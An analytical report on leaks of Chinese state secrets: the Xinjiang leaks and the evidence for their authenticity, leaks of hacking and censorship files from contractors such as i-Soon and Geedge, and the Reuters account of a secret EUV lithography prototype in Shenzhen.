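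### Asiye Abdulaheb and the people behind her

In December 2019 Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman in the Netherlands, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that she had passed on the Cables. DutchNews' *Woman who revealed details of Chinese Uighur camps tells of death threats* (2019) reports that ICIJ would not confirm its source. Zenz, who had dealt with her directly, later named her as the leaker.

She gave her fullest account to the Uyghur Tribunal in *Witness Statement* (Abdulahad, 2022; the tribunal spelled her surname differently). An insider gave the files to someone outside China, whom she refused to name. That person offered them to others, got no reply, and on 23 June 2019 sent them to her, a former journalist who had studied translation from Chinese. The same day, she posted a page with Zhu's signature on Twitter to see how people would react. Zenz and Rian Thum, another researcher, asked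 her to take it down, and she sent them the rest.

The tweet helped her find serious readers, but it also alerted Beijing, five months before publication, that someone had the telegram. In July, strangers posing as well-known activists and journalists asked her for the documents, but their spelling mistakes gave them away. Hackers got into her accounts. One message threatened to leave her body in the black rubbish bin outside her door.

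That September, an old friend from Xinjiang's state security bureau invited her former husband, Jasur Abibula, to Dubai. She said agents drove him into the desert, told him nobody would find his body there, and offered him money for his help. They gave him a USB stick that would let them monitor her computer. The couple handed it to the Dutch police. The Alliance for Securing Democracy noted that reporters could not independently verify Abibula's story, though it resembled the harassment of Uyghurs elsewhere in Europe.

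Abdulaheb's testimony is partly confused. She described the June file as a list of hundreds of detainees, which fits the Karakax List much better than the Cables. Zenz received the list only days after the Cables came out. She also told the tribunal that the two were halves of one large document, so she may have merged them in her memory. The main events are better supported, since the tweet was public and Zenz confirmed her role.

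Going public probably gave her some protection, because an attack on her would have made headlines. The police also installed a security system in her home. The insider who took the files and the New York Times' source have no such protection, and the public does not know whether they are free, in prison or dead.

### Arrests and burned records in Xinjiang

VOA's *AP Exclusive*, an Associated Press report from December 2019, described the search for the leakers. Citing four anonymous people in contact with government employees in Xinjiang, it reported that the authorities had rounded up some government workers, including an entire family of civil servants. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist in exile, said that police had detained his wife's parents, siblings and in-laws, who as far as he knew had nothing to do with the leaks. It is not publicly known how many people the authorities held or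 whether the leakers were among them.

The authorities also had records destroyed. Local officials had to burn paper forms showing residents' detention status, offices had to throw away computers, and some teachers and district employees had to delete work chat groups and clear their phones and cloud storage. A former detainee abroad said that eight officers had searched his ex-wife's home for his old release papers and threatened her with life in prison if she could not produce them.

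Some of these orders dated from October, a month before either leak appeared in the press. Abdulaheb's tweet in June may have prompted them, though the authorities could also have learned of the New York Times' year-long project. The orders are also stronger evidence that the Cables were real than the embassy's statements are that they were fake. A government faced with a forgery would gain little by burning its own files, which might have helped it expose the fake.

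The new rules required camp data to be kept on offline databases, in rooms with restricted access, to keep hackers out. Police files that an intruder had copied were still published in 2022.

### What foreign governments did

In early December 2019 the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which aimed to pressure China over the detentions. Beijing denounced it as meddling, and state media reported that the government was considering visa bans on American officials. The leaks may have won the bill some votes, but Congress had been working on it before they came out.

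Allen-Ebrahimian expected little from most other governments. She said they had already known about the camps and that China had become too powerful to punish. In March 2019 the foreign ministers of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which represents mostly Muslim countries, had praised Beijing's care for its Muslim citizens. The documents could remove a government's excuse that it was unsure what was happening, but they did not reduce the risks of confronting China.

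### Why the documents took two years to appear

| Document | Written | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech after the station attack | 2014 | November 2019 | More than five years |
| Platform bulletins | June 2017 | November 2019 | 29 months |
| Telegram | November 2017 | November 2019 | Two years |
| Court judgment | 2018 | November 2019 | At most 18 months |
| Karakax List | Latest date March 2019 | February 2020 | 11 months or less |

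Allen-Ebrahimian attributed the delay to the time it takes leakers to find the right outlet and the outlet to check the documents. This fits the Xinjiang Papers fairly well, since the New York Times had worked on them for about a year. It explains less of the delay in the China Cables, which appeared five months after Abdulaheb received them.

The Karakax List helps to date the leak of the Cables. If both left Xinjiang in the same batch, as Abdulaheb said, the batch cannot have left before March 2019. The telegram would then have stayed inside China for at least 16 of the 24 months between its writing and its publication. The insider may have obtained it late, or may have had it all along and needed that time to find a safe way to send it.

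## The Xinjiang Police Files, 2022

Beijing's clean-up of local records after the 2019 leaks did not prevent another leak. On 24 May 2022 news organisations in several countries published photographs and documents from police computers in Konasheher county, near the southern city of Kashgar, and Tekes county, in the north-west of Xinjiang. An anonymous outsider had copied the files and given them to Adrian Zenz, who had analysed the earlier leaks. The files include speeches by senior officials, instructions for camp guards and portraits of thousands of residents, many of them detainees.

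### What the outsider handed over

In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) described his source as a person acting alone who contacted him unexpectedly, set no conditions and wanted to stay anonymous for safety. Some of the files were encrypted, and the source could open only part of them. Zenz said he had played no role in obtaining or decrypting the files. Epp, Giesen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Datenleak gibt einzigartigen Einblick in Chinas brutalen Unterdrückungsapparat*, published in the German magazine Der Spiegel, that nobody paid for the material. Zenz passed the collection, more than ten gigabytes, to 14 media partners, including the BBC, Le Monde and ICIJ.

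The tens of thousands of files date from the 2000s to the end of 2018. Besides the speeches and portraits, they include staff lists and training slides on the use of handcuffs. ICIJ also described a plan in the files for watching a group of European diplomats who visited in the summer of 2018. Several files are stamped 机密 (secret), the middle legal grade of classification, though Zenz translates it as "confidential".

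His team used a computer script to extract people's details from 454 spreadsheets, nearly all from 2017 and 2018.

| Material | Count |
|---|---|
| People named in the spreadsheets | About 301,000 |
| Non-Han residents of Konasheher among them | 282,492, of whom 184,803 were adults |
| Those adults with at least one record of detention or imprisonment | About 23,447 (12.7 per cent) |
| Those adults with at least two such records | About 22,762 (12.3 per cent) |
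| Portraits from police stations and detention centres | 5,074 |
| Photographed people with at least two records of detention | 2,884 |

The police took the portraits between January and July 2018, apparently as part of a drive to collect biometric data from much of the population. A portrait alone does not show that someone was detained, so Zenz counted only people whom the spreadsheets also listed as detained. The youngest was Rahile Omer, who was 14 when police detained and photographed her. The IJOP, the police data platform, had flagged her for a connection to an existing case, and her parents were already in custody. Epp and colleagues found a man serving 12 years for "preparing a terrorist act" because he had exercised at a gym for two weeks in 2011.

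### Orders to shoot escapees

In May 2017 Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's Party secretary, told security officials to shoot dead any detainee who tried to escape, even by running a few steps. In June 2018 he told them to open fire on anyone who moved against a detention facility. He told officials to "first kill and then report" if anyone challenged the authorities as rioters had in 2009. The transcripts are blunter than the formal documents in the earlier leaks, probably because someone typed them up from recordings.

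The instructions for one of Konasheher's camps required guards to seal the camp if detainees tried to escape during a shower, a haircut or a video call, while an armed team surrounded the building. If people ignored spoken commands, police could fire a warning shot and were then to shoot them dead. Guards in the watchtowers had sniper rifles and machine guns. In October 2018 the police planned to move 505 detainees from another camp in hoods and shackles, with their hands cuffed behind their backs.

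These papers are strong evidence against Beijing's claim that the camps were schools which students could leave, but weaker evidence of what happened to people who tried to escape. Zenz describes orders and drills but no actual shooting, and notes that no camp survivor has testified to a successful escape.

Some details in the files make the camps look better. Chen boasted of air-conditioning and daily meat, and a police plan from Ili, the prefecture that includes Tekes, included fans and mung bean soup for the heat. A camp document said staff should respect minority customs and detainees should have enough to eat, but former detainees remembered starvation rations.

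### Zhao Kezhi's speech

Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, spent five days in Xinjiang in June 2018 and spoke to its officials in Urumqi on the 15th. A copy of his speech was on the Konasheher police network. The Diplomat (2022) reported that it was marked "Classified Document, Return After Reading". The English translation has "SECRET" at the top, but the Chinese label, 密级文件, means only that the document is classified at some level.

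Zhao (2018), in *Speech Given While Listening to the Report on Public Security and Stability*, praised the re-education programme and said it had to continue for a long time. He also complained repeatedly that prisons and detention centres were far over capacity. Politburo member Guo Shengkun had looked into the problem in April 2017. According to Zhao, Xi Jinping then demanded more staff, more capacity and more investment "within the set time frame".

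In *Hacked Chinese government files gives new insights on the mass detention*, PBS quoted Zenz as saying that Xi had told the government Xinjiang needed more and larger camps. Zhao's speech doesn't quite support this. Guo had been investigating prisons and detention, and the measures Zhao listed in response to Xi's order were mainly for prisons: 1,300 new staff posts, the transfer of 27,000 prisoners to a state corporation that runs its own jails in Xinjiang, and building projects with room for 57,300 more inmates. Zhao discussed the camps' running costs separately and promised that Beijing would increase its support.

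Even so, the speech reveals more about Xi's role than the Xinjiang Papers, in which he never spoke directly about mass detention in camps. It shows that he knew about the overcrowding and ordered an expansion of the prison system while the campaign was under way. On a trip that Xi had approved, his police minister endorsed the camps and presented the programme as part of Xi's strategy. Xi very probably knew about the camps and did not oppose them. The speech's constant praise of Xi is much weaker evidence, since any minister would have included it.

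Zhao said in the speech that two million people in Xinjiang had been influenced by separatist, pan-Turkist or pan-Islamist ideas, and that more than two million in the south had been severely influenced by religious extremism. The two groups probably overlapped. Zenz argued in ChinaFile that these were the kinds of people the authorities wanted to re-educate, and that the speech supported his estimate of one to two million detainees. The figures are consistent with a very large campaign, but they count people the state distrusted, and Zhao did not say how many people had been detained.

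### Checking the faces and names

The filename of each portrait contains the time of the photograph and the person's Chinese identity number, which encodes their date of birth and sex. Zenz's team sorted the portraits by age and sex and looked for faces that did not match. They found a few, such as young children with the numbers of older adults, but official records from Xinjiang often contain such mistakes.

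The team also matched 209 of the numbers with outside sources, but these cover only about 4 per cent of the people it could identify. Of the matches, 195 were with files that Zenz himself had collected from local officials' social media groups. The other 14 came from government websites, a Chinese facial-recognition company's exposed database and the Xinjiang Victims Database, a public list of detainees. Zenz argued that a forger would have used more numbers that were already public. That is reasonable, but with so few matches, outside records cannot confirm most of the identities.

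The Konasheher portraits contain no camera metadata, which would record when and how each picture was taken, so Zenz viewed them in the order of their timestamps. Pictures from the same session showed the same wall marks, doors and iron bars, and sometimes the same guards. In one series of 40 portraits, a woman supervising the detainees wore a name tag from the county's "vocational skills" centre. Keeping the backgrounds consistent across thousands of fake portraits would be much harder than faking one.

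Metadata in the photographs from Tekes shows the same camera serial number in pictures taken a year apart. According to the recorded times, police in one drill went from entering a room to interrogating a detainee in a restraint chair in about four minutes. A forger could alter such data, so the location evidence is more useful. Der Spiegel's investigators matched a picture of the Tekes detention centre to a satellite image, down to two grey doors. Some other pictures included GPS coordinates.

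Relatives provided the most persuasive evidence that the files were authentic. Reporters from Der Spiegel and the BBC travelled to Turkey and the Netherlands to meet families whose relatives appeared in them. In the Dutch town of Alkmaar, Abdurahman Hasan recognised his wife, Tunsagul Nurmemet, from whom he had been separated since 2017. The reporters told him that a court had sentenced her to 16 years for allegedly provoking trouble and gathering a crowd. The Xinjiang Victims Database already had an entry for her, which matched the files on her month of detention and house number but gave a different village. The entry listed her in a camp and did not mention a sentence, so a forger could not have copied the sentence from it.

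The BBC also telephoned the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials. VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just ‘Lies and Rumors’* reports that several answered and confirmed their names and jobs. They were a small share of those called, but each confirmation is good evidence that the staff lists are real.

Der Spiegel reported that outside forensic experts, whom it did not name, had examined a sample of the documents and pictures. USA Today wrote that the media partners could not independently verify all the data and photographs but had found evidence to support Zenz's conclusions. Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, told DW that the files matched the many testimonies his organisation had received.

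### The speeches are harder to verify

Chen's transcripts are plain Word files with a simple heading, and anyone who knew the Party's language well could have typed them. Unlike photographs, they cannot be checked against a face or a building, so Zenz had to rely on other texts to authenticate them.

Official reports confirm that Zhao visited Xinjiang on the stated dates and that Chen spoke to a meeting of officials three days after Zhao's speech. The police bureau of Beihai, a city on China's southern coast, had posted a summary of Zhao's speech that repeats key phrases from the leaked text. The summary is the best outside check on the speech, but it cannot confirm the passages it omits, and a forger could have worked from it.

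The files also overlap with earlier leaks. The camp instructions repeat the slogans of the 2017 telegram in the China Cables and cover the same situations, including lessons, baths and medical visits. On 31 August 2017, the Ili police issued a plan to implement a speech that Chen had given the day before. Outsiders knew about that speech from the Xinjiang Papers before the police files were published. The files also contain a complete copy of one of the Xinjiang Papers, but this is weaker evidence of authenticity because Zenz had already worked on the originals.

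Chen's harshest statements have less direct support. Public reports confirm when he spoke in June 2018, but not that he told police to kill. The strongest evidence is that the same term for shooting people dead appears in his speeches, which came from the Tekes computers, and in camp instructions from Konasheher. But both sets came through the same intruder, so they are not fully independent. The speeches are probably genuine, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the portraits.

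### The case against Zenz and the files

The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* (2022) collected the main objections. Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation in Washington, and many of the accusations against China over Xinjiang rely on his research. The article also said he made a serious mistake in a 2020 paper by attributing 80 per cent of China's net added contraceptive coils in 2018 to Xinjiang, when the correct figure was 8.7 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, because a net figure subtracts removals, but critics are right to check his calculations.

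He also had a personal stake. He had estimated in 2019 that up to 1.8 million people had been interned, and he then received, analysed and helped to translate files that supported him. But journalists made their own checks, in which Abdurahman Hasan recognised his wife and police officers answered the listed telephone numbers. His ties to his employer do not explain those results. The objection applies more to his interpretation, as with Xi's order on prisons, and to the figure of 12 per cent, which his team calculated with a script that he says produces some errors.

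Two academics reviewed Zenz's paper for the *Journal of the European Association for Chinese Studies*, and the journal's editors told the Libertarian Institute that both had access to the metadata. Outsiders still cannot fully repeat the calculation. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *New Evidence From the Xinjiang Police Files Spotlights Forced Labor Risk* says that the foundation and Zenz only "partially released" the collection. Zenz withheld files full of personal details and offered them to researchers on request. Withholding them protects the victims but leaves the public relying on Zenz and the media partners.

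The foundation was also careless with the files. Internet users noticed that the metadata of some published documents named Zenz and Ilshat Kokbore, a Uyghur activist. The foundation said that people helping with review and translation had saved the files without changing their contents, and it replaced them with the originals. Some documents also contained traditional Chinese characters, which mainland offices rarely use. The foundation attributed these to fonts on the recipients' computers, but the Libertarian Institute replied that the same characters seemed to appear in other file types. Some portraits have odd colours or distortions, which critics took as signs of computer-generated faces. Zenz said the damage had happened during decryption. Both explanations are plausible, and a fake-face program could not have produced portraits that families abroad recognised. The institute conceded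 that some or all of the files might be authentic.

The source's anonymity is harder to overcome, because nobody can question the intruder in public about what he left out or added. He could also have worked for a foreign intelligence service. That would help explain his motives, but it would not change the fact that the people in the portraits are real.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the leak "the latest example of the anti-China forces' smearing of Xinjiang". The embassy in Washington praised the region's "deradicalization measures" and did not answer the journalists' questions about the files. Neither identified any document as forged. Beijing could have tested the files' authenticity far more easily than anyone abroad, for example by letting reporters visit some of the people in the portraits at their homes.

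The files appeared while Michelle Bachelet, the UN human rights chief, was visiting Xinjiang. The publishers seem to have chosen this timing to get attention, but it has no bearing on the files' authenticity. Her office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August and stated that it had assessed the credibility of the documents it used (OHCHR 2022). ISHR's *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* (2022), an explainer by a human rights group, links to the Police Files as an example of the official documents behind the assessment.

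### What two counties say about a region

The number of detainees across Xinjiang cannot simply be extrapolated from Konasheher, because detention rates may have differed elsewhere. About 13 million Turkic Muslims lived in the region. If the same share of them were adults as in the Konasheher spreadsheets, and the authorities detained adults at Konasheher's rate of 12.3 per cent, the total would be about 1.05 million. If the average rate across the region was half of Konasheher's, the total would be about 520,000.

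Konasheher was probably worse than average. It lies in the south, where Uyghurs make up most of the population and Beijing saw the greatest threat. Xi had visited one of its townships in 2014 and praised its security work, so local officials may have been keen to please him. A comparable share for Tekes would have helped to show how much the north differed, but Zenz did not publish one.

On the other hand, the spreadsheets mostly stop in 2018, so they miss people the police detained later. The 12 per cent includes prisoners as well as people in camps. In August 2018 Konasheher's two main camps held about 8,000 people, roughly a third of the adults with two records of detention. The files therefore make it very likely that the regional total was several hundred thousand or more. They are consistent with a million but don't establish the exact number.

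The two counties are better evidence of policy because they are in different prefectures, one in the south of Xinjiang and one in the north, yet both followed orders that Chen had issued for the whole region. Both also used the same slogans as a regional telegram, which unusually brutal local police chiefs would not explain.

### How a county police office came to hold a minister's speech

Zhao's speech, like those in the Xinjiang Papers, had to reach the people who would carry out its instructions. County police ran the detention centres and guarded the camps, so an intruder who got into a county office's computers could read what a minister had said in a closed meeting. Xinjiang has about a hundred counties and county-level cities. If many of them received the speech, an intruder could obtain it by breaching only the least secure of their computers.

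The marking "Return After Reading" was meant to control paper copies and did not protect a copy once somebody had put it on the police network. The law bans putting unprotected classified systems online, so either officials in the two counties had put secret papers on the wrong computers or the protection had failed. Zenz did not publish enough detail to show which.

There is no public sign that anyone noticed an outsider copying tens of thousands of files. The authorities monitored their own guards more successfully. In July 2018, a young policeman in a Konasheher watchtower who disliked the canteen food ordered a chicken dish and switched off the surveillance system so that it would not record the delivery. This set off an alert at the prefecture's command centre, and he spent three days in confinement.

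It is not known when he copied the files. One document has a creation date of December 2021, but the foundation attributed that date to its decryption, and he could have copied them years earlier. If he did so before October 2019, the order to move camp records offline came too late to protect them, and if he did so afterwards, two county police forces had not fully obeyed it. Zhao's speech remained out of public view for almost four years, longer than the telegram in the China Cables.

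## State work done by companies: i-Soon, Geedge and the Shenzhen chip machine

The county police in Xinjiang lost files from their own computers, but Chinese agencies also give a lot of secret work to companies, and information leaks from those companies too. In February 2024 somebody posted the internal files of i-Soon, a firm that hacked foreign targets for the police and the MSS, on a public website. Files from Geedge Networks, which sells censorship systems to foreign governments, became public in September 2025. Three months later, unnamed people told Reuters about a secret project in Shenzhen to build the kind of machine needed to make the most advanced computer chips.

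### i-Soon's customers and prices

Wu Haibo, a patriotic hacker turned businessman, founded i-Soon in Shanghai in 2010. Its registration papers listed 72 employees, and about 100 people worked there at the time of the leak, according to *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* (2024), a presentation for the French information security association OSSIR. The company was a certified supplier to the MPS's cyber bureau and held a "Class II" secrecy qualification, the state's formal approval to do secret work in weapons research and production.

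Despite its certificate, the company had minimal security at its Chengdu offices, which were open to the public, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Taipei Times. Top executives also discussed business on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that lacks end-to-end encryption. Bajak and Kang (2024) noted in *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* that posters in the offices told staff that guarding the Party's and the country's secrets was every citizen's duty.

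The leaker prepared in advance. *Unmasking I-Soon*, an analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, found that someone registered an email address on 15 January 2024 and used it on 16 February to start uploading files to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The upload contained marketing documents, screenshots and thousands of chat messages between employees and clients. An analyst in Taiwan came across it and told others on social media.

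Until the leak, i-Soon's website listed the MPS, 11 provincial-level security bureaus and about 40 city police departments as customers. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, said the files indicated that the MSS and the PLA were sponsors too.

The files revealed more about what the customers bought. i-Soon charged $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. It looked for stolen databases that would suit a particular region, such as Vietnamese traffic data for Yunnan, which borders Vietnam, or data on exiled Tibetans for the government of Tibet. It offered to help the Xinjiang police track Uyghurs in Central and South-East Asia, though the leaked contract was a draft and it is unclear whether the police signed it. Executives paid a man tens of thousands of yuan in "introduction fees" for a 285,000-yuan (about $40,000) contract with police in Hebei province.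 The MPS gave companies working examples of how to exploit flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about.

Zheng and Gao (2024), in *A treasure trove of allegedly leaked documents on GitHub*, reported for Bloomberg that the files appeared to show successful attacks on Britain's foreign office and NATO's secretary general. SentinelOne also listed NATO among the apparent victims. Bajak and Kang wrote that the Associated Press had found a few chats about NATO but no sign of a successful hack of any member country. The Associated Press's reading is safer, because i-Soon's salesmen had an incentive to exaggerate the company's abilities, and some customers complained about the quality of the data they received.

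### Who posted the files

The files suggest many possible suspects in the leak. Employees complained about low salaries and unequal pay, and hoped to move to a bigger competitor, Qi An Xin. Most had a vocational qualification rather than a university degree. Profits were thin, clients were slow to pay and rival firms were poaching one another's staff.

Hultquist thought the leaker could be a dissatisfied insider, a rival contractor or a rival intelligence service. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, said the suspects included American and allied cyber operators, since they would like to expose Chinese hacking. David Robinson, co-founder of an Australian security company, called the release "a very curated leak" and thought it looked like a reprisal. SentinelOne also suspected that someone had chosen the files to embarrass i-Soon.

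The simplest explanation for the leak is an angry current or former employee, who would have had the chats and a reason to include the complaints about pay. But a competitor who had hired one of i-Soon's staff could have obtained and chosen the same material. A foreign intelligence service is less likely, because publishing the files would have prompted i-Soon to change its methods and probably ended the service's access. When reporters visited Chengdu the following week, two employees told them that the company and the police were both investigating. Managers had told staff to carry on as normal.

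### The American charges

Those two employees also confirmed that the leak had happened, which is better evidence than most leaks have. Two security companies found supporting technical evidence. ESET connected i-Soon to a hacking group it had been tracking since the group attacked Hong Kong universities during the student protests. SentinelOne found that addresses and malicious software in the files matched earlier intrusions, although when it wrote, it had not yet decided whether the documents were authentic.

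In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees, including Wu, and two MPS officers, Wang Liyu and Sheng Jing. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) covers this case and a related one against two other hackers. Prosecutors allege that from about 2016 to 2023 i-Soon broke into email accounts, phones and servers, sometimes on orders and sometimes on its own initiative, and sold or tried to sell what it found to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and MPS. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each hacked inbox and, according to the indictment, an extra fee for analysing the contents.

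The charges describe the same business as the leak, with the same sort of customer and similar prices. They aren't fully independent of it, since the investigators could read the leaked files too. But the FBI also thanked victims who had come forward with evidence of intrusions, so the case probably does not rest on the leak alone. All ten defendants were still at large when the charges became public, and no court has tested the evidence against them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a "smear", according to Newser's *US Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in Global Cybercrime* (2025).

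American intelligence may have learned little from the files. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said that Chinese industry's role in running operations and stealing data was "something we've known about", according to The Washington Times (2024). He thought the amount of material had made others in the public sector more aware of this. Experts also told Zheng and Gao that the documents held little highly sensitive information. KrebsOnSecurity, a blog about computer crime, noted that the cache listed the kinds of data i-Soon had taken from its victims but did not include the raw data.

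### Geedge and the export of the Great Firewall

Far more technical material leaked from Geedge Networks. The company's founders in 2018 included Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system. *Geedge Networks Linked to China's Great Firewall Export* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the company has links to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that specialises in analysing internet traffic.

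More than 100,000 internal Geedge documents leaked in 2024. Researchers and reporters studied them for almost a year before publishing, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). InterSecLab, Amnesty International, Justice For Myanmar and the Tor Project took part. Daily Security Review lists the media partners as the Globe and Mail, Der Standard, Follow the Money and Paper Trail Media. They published in the second week of September 2025. On 11 September, a hacktivist collective called Enlace Hacktivista released the whole set, including source code and records of customers' installations. It totals 572 gibibytes (just over 600 gigabytes), more than 3,000 times the size of the i-Soon leak.

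The foreign customers named in the files are Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. Kazakhstan was the first, from 2018, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced a system from Sandvine, a Western company that left in 2023, and apparently reused Sandvine's hardware. Geedge's product inspects the internet traffic passing through a country's network. Governments can use it to block websites and virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide users' online activity), slow particular services or cut off the internet. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes modules that let officials search for VPN users. Geedge can also test new functions in China and then send them to customers in software updates.

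Geedge also worked for the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang and Fujian province. Minutes of a 2024 meeting, which The Globe and Mail reviewed, describe blocking censorship-evasion tools in Xinjiang as part of a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation". The company's files held both foreign sales contracts and this material, which is much closer to a state secret.

Researchers can test leaked source code against real networks. If the code blocks a certain kind of connection, they can try that connection from inside Pakistan or Kazakhstan and see whether it fails. A wholesale forgery is very unlikely, because the forger would have had to write software that matched the behaviour of several countries' networks. The hacktivists' release doesn't show who first took the files from the company, or why.

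### Newer leaks from contractors

In early November 2025 an unknown person posted files from Knownsec, a large Chinese security firm, on GitHub. Hackread's *Chinese Tech Firm Leak Reportedly Exposes State Linked Hacking* reports that the files, more than 12,000 in all, soon disappeared and that someone may have stolen the data as early as 2023. The files allegedly describe 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and three terabytes of call records from a South Korean telephone company. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* called the leak "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's.

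The Knownsec evidence is also harder for the public to check. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) relied on images of 65 documents, about half a per cent of the total, because few people had downloaded the collection before it disappeared. Another company, Resecurity, had analysed the full set. *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak*, by the Israeli security firm KELA, describes Knownsec as a contractor for the MPS but keeps the word "alleged" in its title.

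In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* reported on source code and training material for "Expedition Cloud", a platform on which attackers can practise against copies of neighbouring countries' networks. According to *Inside Expedition Cloud*, published by the less established outlet Breached.company, malware infected the personal device of a developer at CyberPeace, a security company in Nanjing, and copied its contents, including these files, to a server that anyone could open. If that is right, nobody at the company leaked the files deliberately.

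### Why contracting widens access

When a ministry hires a company, the company's engineers, managers and sales staff may also learn about the task. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. A firm of 100 people would have about a 10 per cent chance of a leak that year, and ten such firms would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The real chance varies a lot from person to person, and is probably higher for an underpaid hacker at a struggling company than for a career officer with a pension to lose.

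Companies also need to advertise, so they write down their successes for each new customer, which an MSS bureau would have no need to do. To win work in Xinjiang, i-Soon boasted that it had already hacked counter-terrorism centres in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Each such presentation creates another copy of the information.

A leak from a shared supplier can also expose offices that work separately. According to the i-Soon indictment, the 43 bureaus sometimes operated independently. An officer in one bureau would have known little about what the others were buying, but i-Soon's sales department knew a good deal about all of them. One leak from this small company in Chengdu therefore exposed customers across the country.

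Price competition makes this worse. The Associated Press found that smaller subcontractors with inexperienced programmers do much of China's data and cybersecurity work, which has led to poor practices and large leaks. Mei Danowski, an analyst who wrote about i-Soon on her blog, thought the Ministry of Public Security did not mind much and would "hire whoever can get the job done."

These cases don't prove that companies lose secrets more often than ministries do, because China has many security contractors and the public hears only about the ones that leak. Government offices may also be better at hiding their losses.

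### The machine in Shenzhen

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, at about $250 million each. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept them out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there.

On 17 December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype chipmaking machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Daily Sabah published the full text as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people familiar with the project supplied most of the account, and several others confirmed parts of it. They said the team had finished the prototype in early 2025, and that it was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working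 chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The state runs the project. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and research institutes with thousands of engineers. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a close associate of Xi, as the head of the wider semiconductor strategy.

The secrecy was stricter than anything at i-Soon. One veteran of ASML received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by their false names. A second source confirmed the false cards. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Huawei's chip staff often slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. Managers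 kept teams apart so that few people knew the project's full scope. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography components while a camera filmed each desk. The sources said the cameras were there to document the work, but they would also make it risky to photograph a drawing.

Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, and aliases could not stop their former colleagues in the Netherlands from noticing that they had gone. Two serving ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. The project also bought second-hand parts from old ASML machines, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the final buyer. Recruiters, rejected candidates and parts dealers each learned a little about what China wanted.

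Some of the research was public. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Asia Times noted that Chinese media had described two teams working on light sources. This public information was enough to show that China was trying to build such a machine. The sources revealed that a complete prototype existed, where it was and how far it had got. This surprised people in the industry. In April 2025, after the prototype was running, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

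### How reliable the Shenzhen account is

The Reuters account is probably right in outline, although it relies on anonymous sources and Reuters published no photograph or internal document from the laboratory. Beijing did not comment. It had a possible motive for planting the story, since news of a working prototype might persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. But the sources also said that the machine was crude, that the official target was too optimistic and that the project used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. A government trying to discourage export controls would be unlikely to reveal that it was using restricted parts, because that invites stricter controls. The false identity cards would also be an odd detail to invent for propaganda.

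The report contains very little that another engineer could use. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that China would have made meaningful progress if the light source was powerful enough, reliable and reasonably clean. The report gave no figures for any of these, so foreign governments can't tell from it whether the machine is two years or ten years away from making chips.

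Much of the argument abroad was about how the knowledge had reached China. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cited a prominent China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had allowed a "massive security failure". The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters it was developing rules on screening people who work with sensitive technology.

News in 2026 has mostly concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology that makes less advanced chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July, the first step beyond prototypes. In September the Financial Times reported that Huawei was financing lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*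 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship machine used lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. This agrees with the Reuters sources, who said optics were the hardest part to replace, but it does not show whether the EUV prototype has progressed.

### How the three cases differ

| | i-Soon | Geedge | Shenzhen machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaker's motive | Probably grievance or rivalry | Unknown | Unknown |
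| People with access | About 100 staff | Company staff and a linked laboratory; number unknown | Thousands of engineers, few of whom knew the whole project |
| What got out | Files | Files | Spoken accounts |
| Existence | Company and police clients already public | Company already public; details of its exports new | Prototype new |
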